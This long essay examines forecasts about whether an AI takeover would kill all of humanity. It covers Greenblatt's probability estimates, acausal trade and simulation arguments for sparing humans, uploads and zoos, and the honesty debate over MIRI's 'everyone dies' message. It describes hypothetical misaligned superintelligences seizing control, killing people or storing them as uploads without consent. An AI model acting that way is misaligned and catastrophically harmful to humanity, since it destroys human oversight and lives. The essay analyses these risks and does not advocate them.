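In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. If each country makes its own 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania works 50. If Freedonia instead makes extra buns and trades 30 of them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania works 45.

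The comparative advantage calculation assumes that both countries will go on existing whatever happens. Horses could still do useful work after the car arrived, but their work was often worth less than the hay they ate, and many were sent to glue factories. A superintelligence could probably get more from the Earth's land and sunlight than people could pay for them. Yudkowsky is right that people can't count on their labour to keep them alive.

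Greenblatt therefore considers who else might give the AI a reason to spare people. The AI might eventually meet aliens who would reward it for having kept humanity alive. It might also engage in acausal trade, in which agents who cannot communicate cooperate by each acting on a prediction of what the other would do in return.

An example with made-up numbers shows how that could work. It involves two worlds that can never exchange a signal. In the human world, people kept control of their AI and own a billion galaxies. In the paperclip world, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips has taken over. It can also reach a billion galaxies, and it would have to give up one of them to spare its humans.

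The people in the human world want those other humans to live, and the AI wants more paperclips to exist, even in places it will never see. So the people adopt a policy of turning two galaxies into paperclips, but only if they predict that the AI spares its humans. The AI works out that people in their position would adopt this policy. If it spares its humans, it gives up one galaxy's worth of paperclips at home and gains two elsewhere, which it wouldn't get if it killed them. It therefore spares them, and the people in the human world have saved eight billion lives by using two billionths of what they own.

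The AI can't be sure that the human world exists, so it has to multiply what it is offered by the chance of getting it. If it thinks there is a 1% chance that such people exist and would give it two galaxies, the offer is worth only a fiftieth of a galaxy to it, and the deal fails. The people would have to offer more than 100 galaxies. That is still about a ten-millionth of their wealth, so the trade can work even if the AI has a lot of doubt, as long as somebody rich enough cares.

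Each side also has to predict the other accurately. If each tried to simulate the other in full, each simulation would contain another, without end. *Acausal normalcy* proposes that the two sides instead write out arguments or proofs about each other, which avoids this regress and takes much less computing.

Christiano suggests that people who kept control of their own future could run simulations of AIs that wrongly believe they have won, then reward the ones that treat their humans well. An AI that couldn't tell whether it was in such a simulation would have a selfish reason to treat humans well. Greenblatt includes this possibility because it could influence an AI that didn't reason about acausal trade, but he says it is unclear how it would work out.

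In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, Soares (posting as So8res) calls it a common confusion to think that agents who reason in this way would be friendly to one another. The AI in the example isn't friendly, and it spares people only because someone gives it resources in exchange. The argument therefore requires enough parties willing to make that trade, and Soares doubts there would be. In a passage that a commenter quotes under *But why would the AI kill us?*, he asks why benefactors with countless other uses for their resources would spend them on humans in particular rather than on giant gold obelisks.

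Greenblatt agrees that almost everyone might have better uses for their resources, but he replies that a tiny fraction of them would be enough. He thinks powerful beings who care about this sort of thing very likely exist somewhere, including humans in other versions of history or aliens who handled AI more competently. His reply is reasonable if the universe is vast and varied enough, but nobody can check whether it is, and the AI would face the same uncertainty when deciding whether to spare people.

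The AI also might not use the acausal reasoning that these trades require. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that such reasoning may be the best policy by an agent's own standards without helping the agents that use it to gain resources or outcompete others. Training might therefore produce AIs that don't use it. Greenblatt grants that it isn't obvious an AI would care about these trades. He thinks AIs would plausibly be clever enough to make them before their industry killed people, though perhaps not before a violent takeover did.

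### What the buyers would want

A buyer who wanted humanity preserved might not want people to go on living as they do now. A commenter on the Redwood Research notes argues that many aliens might be interested in humans only as curiosities. They might prefer an untouched frozen copy of humanity to one that had changed over millions of years on a reservation, or want a pleasant zoo designed partly for their own purposes. The commenter suspects advanced aliens would respect human choices about as much as people respect the choices of trees.

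The AI might therefore store people as uploads, which are digital copies of their brains that a computer can run. It could sell stored copies to the widest range of buyers, and it could rebuild people's bodies later if a buyer paid for that. Uploads might also take fewer resources. Greenblatt estimates that they would use around a trillionth of the AI's resources, compared with up to a billionth for keeping people physically alive.

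But Greenblatt doesn't think the saving would matter much, because the AI's main loss would be the delay while it rounded people up, whether to shelter them or to scan them. He also expects anyone who paid for human survival to be acting largely out of respect for what humans want. He would therefore be surprised if whoever offered the most wanted to do something to humans that humans consider as bad as death.

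The commenter thinks it would be just as surprising if aliens, out of everything they could care about, wanted the same things as the people alive today. Greenblatt's expectation is plausible if the buyers descend from humans, but if they are aliens it is little more than a hope. The AI also wouldn't need to choose the buyer people would prefer.

People also disagree about whether being uploaded counts as survival. Greenblatt does not count people as dead if they consent to being uploaded, or if they would be content with it on reflection. The commenter thinks most people, given their current beliefs, would regard an upload they never agreed to as closer to death than to life. Another participant expects many religious people to prefer an ordinary death to being copied and traded to aliens. Greenblatt agrees that copies the AI never switched on would be dead, but he thinks running some of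 them would take so few resources that almost any motive would be enough.

### How kindness and trade depend on each other

Greenblatt relies on trade somewhat more than on kindness. He once guessed that trade accounted for about 60% of his hope that AIs would have a motive to spare people. In a later comment he gave a 35% chance that AIs would care enough, even without trade, to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping humans alive. He thought it about 75% likely that trade would give them enough reason, but this rests on two big assumptions, that the AIs care about acausal trade and that nobody offers more for a different outcome. The commenter who worries about zoos thinks the chance that kindness would save people from something like death is at most about 25%, and their own estimate is much lower. They would put the chance for trade below 1% if they weren't allowing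 for being wrong about the whole subject.

Kindness and trade both depend on how common it is for powerful minds to care about weak ones, so they are not independent chances of survival. If humans, after long reflection, turned out not to care about rescuing other humans from a takeover, there would be fewer parties willing to trade for people's survival, and an AI trained on human behaviour would also be less likely to care. Greenblatt accepts this connection. Someone who thinks kindness comes naturally to many sorts of mind will therefore tend to be hopeful about both, while someone who agrees with Yudkowsky that kindness was an accident of human evolution has reason to doubt both.

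## How big is the gap between "everyone" and the estimates?

Read literally, "everyone dies" means the chance of extinction after an AI takeover is at or very near 100%. Greenblatt estimates that chance at about 25%. He also expects about half of the people now living to die, on average across the possible outcomes.

### How Greenblatt reaches 25%

In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt starts with industrial expansion. He guesses an 85% chance that the AIs have at least a small motive to keep people alive. He also sees a 20% chance that such a motive isn't enough, for example because the AIs are impatient or racing one another. He therefore puts the chance that a small motive saves people from expansion at about 70% (85% × 80% = 68%).

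He then lowers the 20% to about 15%, because he thinks there is perhaps a 30% chance that the AIs would give over a thousandth of their resources to keep people alive, which would overcome most of the obstacles. He also allows for the possibility that some AIs might not want to expand quickly. His final estimate is a 25% chance that expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

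A wish to kill or change people adds a 4% chance of extinction, and the takeover itself adds another 5% if expansion doesn't kill everyone. The three figures sum to 24%, or roughly 25%. Adding them slightly overstates the total, because two causes could be present in the same takeover. Treating the causes as independent gives about 22%, but that difference is very small compared with the uncertainty in the inputs.

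In the 75% of cases where humanity survives, Greenblatt expects about 35% of people to die on average. Expected fatalities, averaged over very different outcomes, are therefore 25% × 100% + 75% × 35%, or about 51%.

The result depends mainly on the 85% chance Greenblatt gives to AIs having some reason to spare people. He agrees that AIs with no such reason would kill everyone, and his chance of extinction from expansion is the remaining 15%. A reader who commented under the Redwood Research notes follows the same reasoning but thinks the chance that AIs would care at all is at most 10–15%. The reader gives 1% to concern for people that comes from training, 1% to trade with humans in other versions of history, and 5–10% to dealings with aliens. On those figures, expansion alone would kill everyone about 85–90% of the time. Changing this one input more than triples the chance of extinction.

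In the notes, Greenblatt supports the 85% only by listing reasons why the AIs might want to keep people alive, and he says he ran out of time to discuss them in detail. If his later estimates of 35% for kindness and 75% for trade were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.65 × 0.25, or 84%, almost exactly the figure in the notes. But he accepts that the two are linked, which makes it more likely that both fail, and his 75% already assumes some favourable conditions. By his own reasoning, 85% looks somewhat high.

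Greenblatt later became more pessimistic. In a later comment on the Redwood Research notes, he put the chance that expansion kills more than half of humanity, or does something about as bad to them, at around 35%, and the chance of something "effectively like extinction" at around 25%. It's unclear from his wording whether the 25% covers expansion alone or every cause. If it covers every cause, his total hasn't changed. If it covers expansion alone, it replaces his earlier 15%, and adding the other two causes brings his total to about a third.

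### Other estimates of the toll

Levin, who expects a takeover to kill either very few people or nearly all of them, puts expected fatalities given a takeover at about 89%. He starts from three chances that don't assume a takeover:

- a 29% chance that humanity goes extinct or that only a tiny remnant survives in something like a zoo
- an 8% chance that a superintelligence kills more than 1% but less than 99% of people
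- a 63% chance that it kills less than 1%

Levin doesn't show how he gets 89%, but the figure can be reproduced. Suppose that outcomes in the middle group kill half of humanity on average. Expected deaths are then 29% plus 4%, or 33%. Dividing that by 37%, the combined chance of the first two groups, gives 89%. This works only if none of the remaining 63%, the outcomes in which less than 1% of people die, are takeovers. If 10 of those 63 percentage points were takeovers that killed almost nobody, expected fatalities in a takeover would fall to 33 divided by 47, or about 70%. Levin's estimate may therefore be so high partly because it leaves out takeovers that kill almost nobody.

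Christiano's figures are closer to Greenblatt's. In 2023 he gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover and an 11% chance that most humans die because of one, which implies that about half of takeovers kill most people. He gave no separate figure for everyone dying because of a takeover, but it could be at most 11%. When he joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, he wrote that he expects humans to lose control permanently of any superintelligence they build without more robust alignment, and that if this happens, "most people could die" (quoted in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026). He is much more confident about the loss of control than about the deaths, and he doesn't predict that everyone would die.

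Another way to estimate the odds is to look for past events that a takeover might resemble. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) collected several sets of such events and used them to set starting odds that people could adjust as they learned more. The expected degree of AI control over the world came out far higher than the chance of human extinction. This is only weak support for the idea that takeover and extinction are quite different forecasts, because Freitas Groff calls the exercise rough and says it required many subjective judgments, and no past event is clearly of the same kind as a takeover by superintelligent machines.

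### Takeover and lethality

Most public forecasts give a single figure for the chance that AI wipes out humanity. If extinction comes through a takeover, that figure is the product of two others:

P(everyone dies) = P(takeover) × P(extinction given takeover)

The following table uses made-up values.

| | A takeover has a 90% chance of killing everyone | A takeover has a 25% chance of killing everyone |
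|---|---|---|
| **80% chance of takeover** | 72% | 20% |
| **20% chance of takeover** | 18% | 5% |

Someone who thinks a takeover is likely but humanity would usually survive it might put the risk of extinction at 20%, while someone who thinks a takeover is unlikely but almost always fatal might put it at 18%. They would give nearly the same answer in a survey about extinction, despite disagreeing on both points. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, puts the risk of extinction at 10–20%, and we can't tell from that figure alone which of the two he resembles.

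Some people give a moderate overall probability of doom but take a grim view of what a takeover would bring. In *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*, Shapira largely shares Yudkowsky's outlook and thinks a superintelligence that doesn't already value humanity would not spare us. He still puts the overall probability at only 50%, presumably mostly because he is unsure whether anyone will build such a system and lose control of it.

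Soares's totals are higher. In an interview with Persuasion, he said the most likely result of building a superintelligence is "literally everybody on the planet dying". That assumes somebody builds one. In October 2026 he gave a forecast without that assumption. Business Today's *‘AI could end humanity in...’* reports that when an interviewer asked whether humans might not be around in ten years, he said it looked "more than 50%" likely to him. For this to happen through a takeover, somebody has to build a superintelligence, it has to take over, and it has to kill everyone, all within ten years. If Soares thought, say, that there was a 60% chance of somebody building one in time, he would have to put the chance of the other two steps both happening at over 83%.

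Yudkowsky's 99.5%, which opens DT Next's *DoomsdAI*, was the chance that AI would kill one particular reporter. If that reporter is as likely to be killed as anyone else, this chance equals the expected share of humanity killed. The figure is therefore more like Greenblatt's 50% for expected fatalities than his 25% for extinction. But Greenblatt assumes that a takeover has happened, while Yudkowsky's figure also leaves almost no chance that humanity avoids one.

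Across the whole range of forecasts, the chance of takeover explains more of the disagreement than the chance that a takeover kills everyone. A RAND researcher writes in Scientific American that forecasters often put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0 and 10%. A forecaster who says 95% is 95 times higher than one who says 1%. Published guesses about how often a takeover would kill everyone run from about 25% to nearly 100%, a factor of four. Even if these two forecasters differed by that much, their estimates of the chance of takeover would still have to differ by a factor of about 24.

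Christiano's 2023 figures show the same thing on a smaller scale. If he came to believe that every takeover kills everyone, his estimated chance of extinction from a takeover would rise to 22%. If he instead came to believe that a takeover was certain, and changed nothing else, his estimated chance that most people die would rise to about 50%.

But among people who already expect a takeover, most of the gap comes from how lethal they think it would be. In the top row of the table, the 72% and 20% figures differ only because of lethality. MIRI and critics like Greenblatt also disagree largely about lethality.

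### What counts as doom

People in the field often give their estimate as a "p(doom)", the probability that AI causes a disaster on the largest scale. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* notes that some people use the term to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. The article lists estimates from 10% to 99.99% together, although they don't all measure the same thing. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", according to Axios. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, gave a chance of over 10% for human extinction within ten years. Because these two figures measure different outcomes, they don't show that Amodei is the more worried of the two.

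Surveys can also group extinction with other outcomes. IBTimes UK's *AI Expert Says He Stopped Saving for Retirement* cites an AI Impacts survey in which 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to "human extinction or severe disempowerment". A researcher who was sure humanity would survive under AI rule could have given a high probability. The survey is evidence that many researchers fear a disaster, but it can't show how many expect everyone to die.

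One person can also give several estimates that could each be quoted as their p(doom). In 2023, Christiano gave a 22% chance of AI takeover and a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. Takeover accounted for 11 percentage points of that 20%, and other causes, such as more destructive wars, accounted for the rest. He also gave a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future in the same period.

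Alexander's figures are similar in this respect. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he gives a 20% chance that the first AIs humans can no longer stop will want to eliminate humanity. If they don't, he gives a 30% chance that something else will permanently limit humanity's potential, such as partly misaligned AIs, a regime with abhorrent values or a nuclear war. Since 30% of the remaining 80% is 24%, his total for permanent disaster is 44%, and less than half of that comes from AIs that want humans gone. He also thinks the 20% would be 50% if companies worked on safety only as much as ordinary commercial incentives encouraged. That increase comes from companies aligning their AIs less well, not from a change in what a hostile AI would do.

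### What counts as death

Even a forecast strictly about extinction depends on who counts as dead. Suppose, with invented figures, that 25% of takeovers leave everyone dead in the ordinary sense, 20% upload everyone without their consent, and 55% leave at least some people with living bodies. Someone who counts the uploads as survivors would put the chance of extinction after a takeover at 25%, while someone who doesn't would put it at 45%, though both expect the AIs to do the same things.

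Greenblatt counts such uploads as dead unless they would be content on reflection, but he is inconsistent about how much this matters. In one comment on the Redwood Research notes, he says that counting uploads without informed consent as deaths wouldn't change his numbers much. In the comment with his gloomier figures, he says the details of what counts as extinction might matter a good deal, and that his uncertainty about them explains much of the change in his figures. The commenter who argued with him about uploads suggested settling part of the dispute with an online poll asking ordinary people what they would call death.

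Stored copies of people cause a similar difficulty. A commenter considers them effectively dead, because the AI would run them only if it met aliens who wanted them, and the chance of that is tiny. Greenblatt expects the AI to run at least some of them, and under his definition humanity would not be extinct if a handful of contented uploads existed, even if everyone else had died.

Survivors in captivity have the same effect. If an AI killed all but 8,000 of eight billion people and kept those in a zoo, 99.9999% of humanity would be dead. Greenblatt would not call this extinction, because he requires every human to be dead, but Levin groups it with extinction. Levin's 29% is therefore not directly comparable with Greenblatt's 25%. They also differ because only Greenblatt's figure assumes a takeover. Expected fatalities are a better measure for comparing such forecasts, because a few thousand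 survivors hardly change the total.

Greenblatt's estimate also covers a much longer period than Soares's, 300 years rather than ten. He has explained that he imagines most of the deaths within a few years, while full extinction could take much longer. If an AI took over in 2030 and the last human died in 2100, Greenblatt's figure would include that extinction, but Soares's would not. Humanity could also die out well within 300 years without a massacre, if an AI prevented all births and let everyone live to old age.

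One commenter distinguishes two kinds of doom. In one, everyone dies suddenly and prematurely within the next hundred years. In the other, far fewer people are born and thrive over at least the next five hundred years than otherwise would have. The first guarantees the second, but not the other way round. The commenter thinks the second is quite likely and the first much less so. "Everyone dies" suggests the first, so a forecast that also counts a slow decline over centuries supports that claim less than its percentage implies.

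Greenblatt's definition can also make the toll look larger. He counts someone whom an AI has drastically rewired without consent as dead, while many people would say that person was alive and had suffered something terrible. He also warns that people who are not dead even by this definition could suffer outcomes as bad as death, or worse, so the 50% of people he expects, on average, to survive would not necessarily be well off.

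### How soft the numbers are

Greenblatt calls his text "pretty low-effort notes" on a very speculative topic. When a LessWrong moderator chose to promote them, partly because their conclusion differed from the book's, Greenblatt replied that it was sad nobody had written something better to promote. He originally wrote the notes to explain why he expected a much higher death toll than someone else did. This makes it less likely that he meant to play down the danger, but it doesn't make his inputs more accurate.

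His guesses also shifted within a single discussion. In one comment he gave a roughly 50% chance that AIs would be kind enough to want humans alive, and in another he gave 35% for something very similar. Christiano said in 2023 that readers should treat his percentages as having half a significant figure, and that he might say 33% one day and 66% the next. Hinton gives such estimates himself, but Axios reports that he told CNN anyone who does so is "just making a wild guess".

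There are no past AI takeovers to check these guesses against, so agreement between forecasters is weak evidence. Greenblatt and Christiano both expect roughly half of humanity to die in a takeover, but they have read and discussed many of the same arguments, so their estimates are not independent. The gap between 25% and 33% in Greenblatt's own figures is too small to mean much, but the gap between 25% and 90% is significant because it comes from a disagreement about whether AIs would have any reason to spare people.

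A commenter on the Redwood Research notes never knows how seriously to take such percentages and wonders whether we know enough to give one. That is a fair objection to Greenblatt's 25%, but it applies at least as strongly to the claim that a takeover would almost certainly kill everyone, which is also a probability estimate, and a much more confident one.

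## Is it honest to say "everyone dies" if some might live?

Greenblatt thinks an AI takeover would have only about a one in four chance of killing everyone, so he could not honestly tell the public that everyone will die. His estimate doesn't make it dishonest for Yudkowsky and Soares to say so, because honesty depends on what speakers believe, not on whether they are right. But they too admit that some people might survive. Whether they can honestly leave that out depends on how unlikely they think survival is, and on how sure anyone must be to state a prediction without qualification.

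### How sure does a speaker have to be?

People often leave out small doubts. Someone who says "I'll be at the station at six" could get a flat tyre, but nobody calls them a liar if that makes them late, because listeners know that plans can go wrong and allow for it.

A high probability doesn't always justify a flat prediction, though. In a lottery with a million tickets and one prize, each ticket has a 99.9999% chance of losing. A friend who says before the draw "your ticket will almost certainly lose" is stating the odds, but one who says "your ticket will lose" sounds as if they know something about the draw. Listeners therefore take a flat prediction to mean that the speaker is nearly sure and has good grounds for it. Critics of the extinction message doubt both that its speakers are nearly sure and that they have good grounds.

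A warning can be honest without mentioning every unlikely exception. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they mean the title the way someone might shout "Don't drink that! You'll die!" to a friend about to drink poison. A brilliant doctor might conceivably save the friend but leave them paralysed from the neck down. The shout is still honest, because it is meant to stop the friend from drinking, and a slim chance of surviving paralysed is no reason to drink.

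But the friend presumably accepts that poison kills and has no time to hear a percentage, while a senator reading a book about AI has time and may be reading it to find out how likely death is. People also shout warnings when the danger is fairly small. A parent might call "you'll fall!" to a child on a wall while thinking the chance is one in five. If "everyone dies" were that kind of warning, the senator could learn almost nothing about the odds from it. Yudkowsky and Soares don't ask for that much leeway, since they call extinction overwhelmingly more likely than survival, and it is fair to hold them to that claim.

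Soares uses softer wording when he has more room to explain. On Clearer Thinking, for example, he said people "tend to die" if AIs don't care about them.

### The exchange over MIRI's strategy

In May 2024, MIRI published a communications strategy for its move from technical research towards policy and public persuasion. It wanted major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI systems worldwide, and argued that governments would pass strong enough laws only if policymakers understood that building misaligned smarter-than-human systems "will kill everyone, including their children". It had rejected advice to be more diplomatic, and described its approach as "simply telling the truth as we know it". It also said it wanted technical audiences to hold it to a high standard.

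Commenting on the strategy on LessWrong, Greenblatt objected that, as far as he could tell, Yudkowsky and Soares did not believe a takeover would kill literally all humans, and he quoted passages from their writing as evidence. Another commenter replied that the passages were compatible with a belief that this outcome was very likely. The commenter argued that someone who is 99.99% sure of an event can reasonably say "it will happen" to be brief, as long as they give their honest estimate whenever the question comes up.

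Greenblatt agreed, and his threshold was much lower than 99.99%. He thought anyone more than 75% sure that AI would kill literally everyone could honestly say so. He would even allow "everyone dies" if the AI kept brain scans of some people and sold them to aliens, though he wanted a caveat about this in some places. He doubted that Yudkowsky and Soares were more than 75% sure. The other commenter said they would be very surprised if the two were not.

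Greenblatt based his doubt partly on talking to Soares in person and partly on a written remark. Soares had said he was "not trying to argue with high confidence" that humanity wouldn't get a small future on a spare asteroid turned into a computer, in an alien zoo, or perhaps even around a star of its own. This alone is weak evidence, because people can be confident of something without arguing for it. But Soares added that he had not thought much about whether the asteroid, the zoo, distant simulations or oblivion was most likely, which makes it hard to see how he could be nearly sure of oblivion.

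A MIRI employee said they would not feel comfortable saying "AI is going to kill everyone" if they gave even a 10% chance to the kind of small future Soares had described. They thought it was far less likely than that, and would be surprised if Soares put it at 10% or more. They thought some colleagues were much less pessimistic, and did not expect those colleagues to use such language. If MIRI came to believe that humans would survive but lose the wider universe, they would want it to change its message, even to a less punchy one.

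So the MIRI employee, who defended the message, had a stricter standard for making a flat claim than Greenblatt, who criticized it. Greenblatt would accept one from someone who was 80% sure, but the MIRI employee would not feel comfortable making one at that level of confidence. They disagreed about what Yudkowsky and Soares believed and how likely survival was.

MIRI's research leaders reportedly put the chance of extinction above 90%. This implies that they are at least that confident that a takeover would kill everyone, which exceeds both thresholds. It is good evidence that they mean what they say, although it still matters which outcomes they count as death.

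People who sincerely believe that everyone will die may still lack good grounds for believing it. One critic said that reasonable people who hear that misaligned AIs will kill literally everyone will ask "but will they?", and that anyone who makes the claim should be able to defend it. The critic thought MIRI had not seriously tried to answer the best objections, which concern slight kindness and trade.

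Some participants thought the dispute was beside the point because much lower odds would be frightening enough. One called 50% a bizarre bar and said that 5% would already worry them. A participant who works full-time on reducing the danger replied that they were asking whether the message was true and honest, not arguing against worry.

### What can a speaker leave out?

Every short message leaves something out, but some omissions mislead people much more than others. One participant argued that newcomers mainly want to know that extinction is a real possibility, and would hardly lose interest if they learned that AIs might later simulate people as pets for one day every billion years. Another said the policymakers they had met wouldn't feel deceived if a speaker left out such exotic scenarios, unless the conversation had lasted for hours or the policymakers had asked directly about edge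 cases.

Kaj Sotala, another participant, thought that if humans survived only as brain scans, which an AI might subject to arbitrary cruelties, most reasonable people would consider this equivalent to everyone being killed, or worse. Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, replied that Greenblatt had a much better kind of survival in mind, in which humans might get "a solar system or two" and live decent lives there. Greenblatt confirmed this, but stressed that he also thought violent conflict and other terrible outcomes were reasonably likely.

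Another commenter argued that the two camps picture different things when they say AIs might be slightly nice. People at MIRI tend to imagine some brain states stored on a hard drive, waiting for a buyer. Others imagine that some share of humanity might die in a violent coup while the rest live fairly normal lives under AI surveillance. The commenter expected the average person to find the hard drive scenario much more alarming, and not necessarily for bad reasons.

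The omission is therefore much more serious if the speaker sees a substantial chance that billions of people would go on living ordinary lives, because almost every listener would want to know that. A speaker who thinks brain scans are the only realistic form of survival will mislead few people by calling that outcome death.

Participants also disagreed about the general rule. One proposed the onion test, which allows speakers to simplify as long as listeners wouldn't be surprised to learn what they had left out. That participant thought speakers should lean towards including details, but that a true detail can sometimes distract people so much that they get a more accurate picture without it.

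Another participant thought this test was too weak. A clever advocate could pass it and say nothing false, yet choose facts only to push the audience towards a decision. The reasons the advocate gave would then not be the real reasons. This participant wanted speakers to aim to inform people by giving them relevant information and letting them combine it with what they already know.

MIRI's plan for the book fits the onion test fairly well. Its 2024 strategy proposed a short book for the general public and a detailed online reference for the nuance the book would have to leave out. A reader who looks up whether some people might survive will find that Yudkowsky and Soares admit it is possible and explain why they consider it so unlikely, although most people who hear the title will never look it up.

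### Caring about one loss and campaigning on another

Greenblatt also suspected that MIRI's leaders cared most about a different loss from the one MIRI warned about. Soares had written that the fate of a few surviving humans did not matter much compared with securing the "cosmic endowment", all the stars and galaxies that humanity could one day reach. For longtermists, who think the long-run future has overwhelming moral importance, a takeover that leaves humanity on one asteroid forever is almost as bad as extinction.

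One participant estimated that humanity could have had about 10²³ times as many resources for life and happiness as it would end up with, and argued that this would mean losing very nearly everything. Habryka was less sure, because he feels very differently about all the stars exploding than about the Earth exploding. Most people would probably feel the same way, since their families live on Earth.

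Greenblatt accused MIRI of making "everyone dies" central to its message because the phrase was so convenient, and of publishing arguments for it that avoided the best objections. When people raised those objections, he said, the answer was that MIRI's leaders hadn't thought much about them, because they would be motivated by much the same concerns even if a few humans survived.

A mismatch like this does not make the claim false. Suppose a man opposes a new road because it would spoil his view, but campaigns against it on the grounds that it would kill the newts in its path. He may be right about the newts, but if someone tells him they have moved, he has little reason to check, because he would oppose the road anyway. Similarly, people who would campaign against superintelligence even if it would not kill everyone have less reason to check whether it would.

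The MIRI employee who brought up the 10% figure agreed that there was "something weird" about arguing so much from extinction when they cared more about the cosmic endowment, but said they cared about both enormously. They predicted that all humans would very probably die by violence and that the universe would very probably lose at least 99% of its potential value. They thought the lost value was more important philosophically, but they were also deeply upset by the thought of their family, friends and everyone else dying soon.

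This convincingly answers the suggestion that the message is insincere, because people can have two real reasons for opposing something and lead with the one their listeners share. The employee also recognised that the situation could lead to deceptive communication in future, so they felt obliged to mention the cosmic endowment fairly regularly in public, though not in every one-minute pitch.

This is a weaker answer to the worry about the newts, because a sincere person can still neglect to check. Greenblatt cares mostly about the long-run future and accepts that his view of a takeover would not change much if it also caused extinction. His remaining complaint is that MIRI was using weak arguments for a claim it did not need.

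### The dispute over the book's title

The argument started again when *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in September 2025. The LessWrong author Raemon defended it in *The title is reasonable* (2025) against people who thought Yudkowsky and Soares had broken a norm of honest discussion. Raemon had heard complaints that they had exaggerated, that they were wildly overconfident, and that the most visible view would now be an extreme and simplified one.

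Raemon rejected the charge of exaggeration outright, saying that years of consistent writing show Yudkowsky and Soares believe the title. On overconfidence, Raemon did not think they had made any obvious mistake in reasoning. Raemon had the most sympathy for the last complaint, but thought people with milder views should respond by arguing for them in public. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that this was pointless if sensational claims spread more easily, since few people would read the milder argument. Raemon later conceded that public debate does penalise careful writing, but thought such writing was still worth doing.

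Raemon is about 60% sure that everyone would die if anyone built such a system, and about 80% sure that the results would be "unrecoverably catastrophic". That 60% is below Greenblatt's 75% standard for flatly saying "everyone dies", but Raemon defends Yudkowsky and Soares for saying it because they are surer.

Raemon compares the book with an imaginary one from the 1950s called *Nuclear War Would Kill Us All*. Raemon thinks that title would have been wrong, but would not have called its authors unreasonable, especially if they had added that civilisation would be in terrible shape even if some people survived. Raemon would have valued corrections to the science but considered attacks on the authors pedantic. This defends the authors' character well, but readers who trusted the title would still have believed something false.

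Neel Nanda, who researches the inner workings of AI models, disagreed with the book's title and thesis but saw no "great epistemic sin" in them. He thought Yudkowsky and Soares were acting reasonably given their beliefs. But he took the book to be defending a chance of death above 98% if companies build superintelligence on the current path, and thought nobody could justify that much confidence about something so complex and unfamiliar. He thought a chance above 20% was easy to defend and high enough to support many of the same conclusions.

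Raemon answered that Nanda was reacting to the book's air of confidence rather than its specific arguments. Nanda replied that no single argument was the problem. He thought many of them could be true or false, and that this left more than a 2% chance of being wrong. His reply is persuasive, because a reader can find every step of an argument plausible and still be far from certain of the conclusion.

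Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, answers the charge of overconfidence differently. He was responding to a review by the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who put the risk of extinction or permanent loss of control at 2.6%. Harms says the book argues that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with modern methods, but not that readers should be more than 90% sure of this. He even thinks a non-expert who finished the book as pessimistic as its authors would be making a mistake, because nobody should become extremely confident about a controversial subject after reading one short book.

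Arguing for a thesis is different from saying how confident readers should be in it. A historian can argue that bad harvests caused a revolution without claiming that every reader should be 90% sure of it, and readers understand that a thesis is open to challenge. But people who assert something also suggest that they firmly believe it, which is why "Everyone will die, but I doubt it" sounds absurd. Harms himself reports that Yudkowsky and Soares call the thesis "an easy call", which is a claim about confidence. His defence also works better for a book that readers study than for a sentence that campaigners repeat to officials, who may take it as a forecast from experts.

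Greenblatt also objected that the claim could shift between a narrow version and a broad one. In the narrow version, everyone would die if a company built superintelligence directly with something like today's methods and understanding. In the broad version, everyone will die on the world's current path unless there is a miracle or a pause of perhaps more than 15 years. He expects companies to have a huge amount of help from less capable AIs before they build a superintelligence, so methods and understanding may be very different by then. Raemon admitted blurring the two versions somewhat and agreed that people can reasonably disagree about how much would have to change.

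In the same discussion, Soares explained why he thinks the title is fair despite some chance of survival. He considers survival less likely than Greenblatt does, and he counts more outcomes as death. For example, he would say humanity had died if an AI replaced people with creatures that resembled them as dogs resemble wolves, or if it sold digital backups of them to aliens. A book title has room for few words, and he expected that adding "except maybe backups of us will be sold to aliens" would only confuse and frustrate most people.

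Greenblatt, who also defines death broadly, replied that this made little difference. He still expected some humans to be alive in the ordinary sense after most takeovers, so he did not want to say "everyone dies". After more than a year of argument, the two mostly agreed on what an honest speaker may say but still disagreed about how likely survival was.

Soares also complained that critics kept calling him overconfident instead of telling the public that they too wanted AI development to stop. He found it strange that someone would give their own technology a 25% chance of killing everyone without adding that the world would be better off if everyone, including them, had to stop. One commenter thought this was a reasonable complaint about writing for a broad audience, but that people on LessWrong could take such shared views for granted and discuss their differences. Soares has a point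 about honesty, since a cautious expert who doesn't say how alarmed they are can also mislead the public.

A MIRI employee, speaking personally, made a similar argument in a separate online discussion of how MIRI should communicate. A critic had suggested that MIRI report the range of expert opinion and say that nobody really knows. The employee answered that MIRI speaks only for itself, and that its leaders would be dishonest if they said "we're really not sure" when they are sure. The critic replied that reporting other experts' opinions is just as honest as giving one's own. Both are right, as long as the audience can tell whose opinion it is hearing.

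Raemon also considered whether Yudkowsky and Soares should have chosen a title that more of their allies could support, such as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Loses*, and answered "maybe". Raemon's main objection was that hardly anyone else was stating the stronger view plainly, and that Yudkowsky and Soares had already toned themselves down for about eight years, with what they considered bad results. But they could have used the milder title honestly, because they also believe that everyone would lose, and Raemon, at 80%, could have made that claim without qualification too.

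## What do the milder public warnings say?

In its 2024 strategy, MIRI gave the warning in about its starkest form, saying that misaligned superintelligence will kill everyone, so governments should shut down the most advanced AI development worldwide. A writer can soften this by saying that superintelligence *might* kill everyone, by describing an outcome in which humans permanently lose power but many survive, or by asking for less, such as outside inspections instead of a shutdown.

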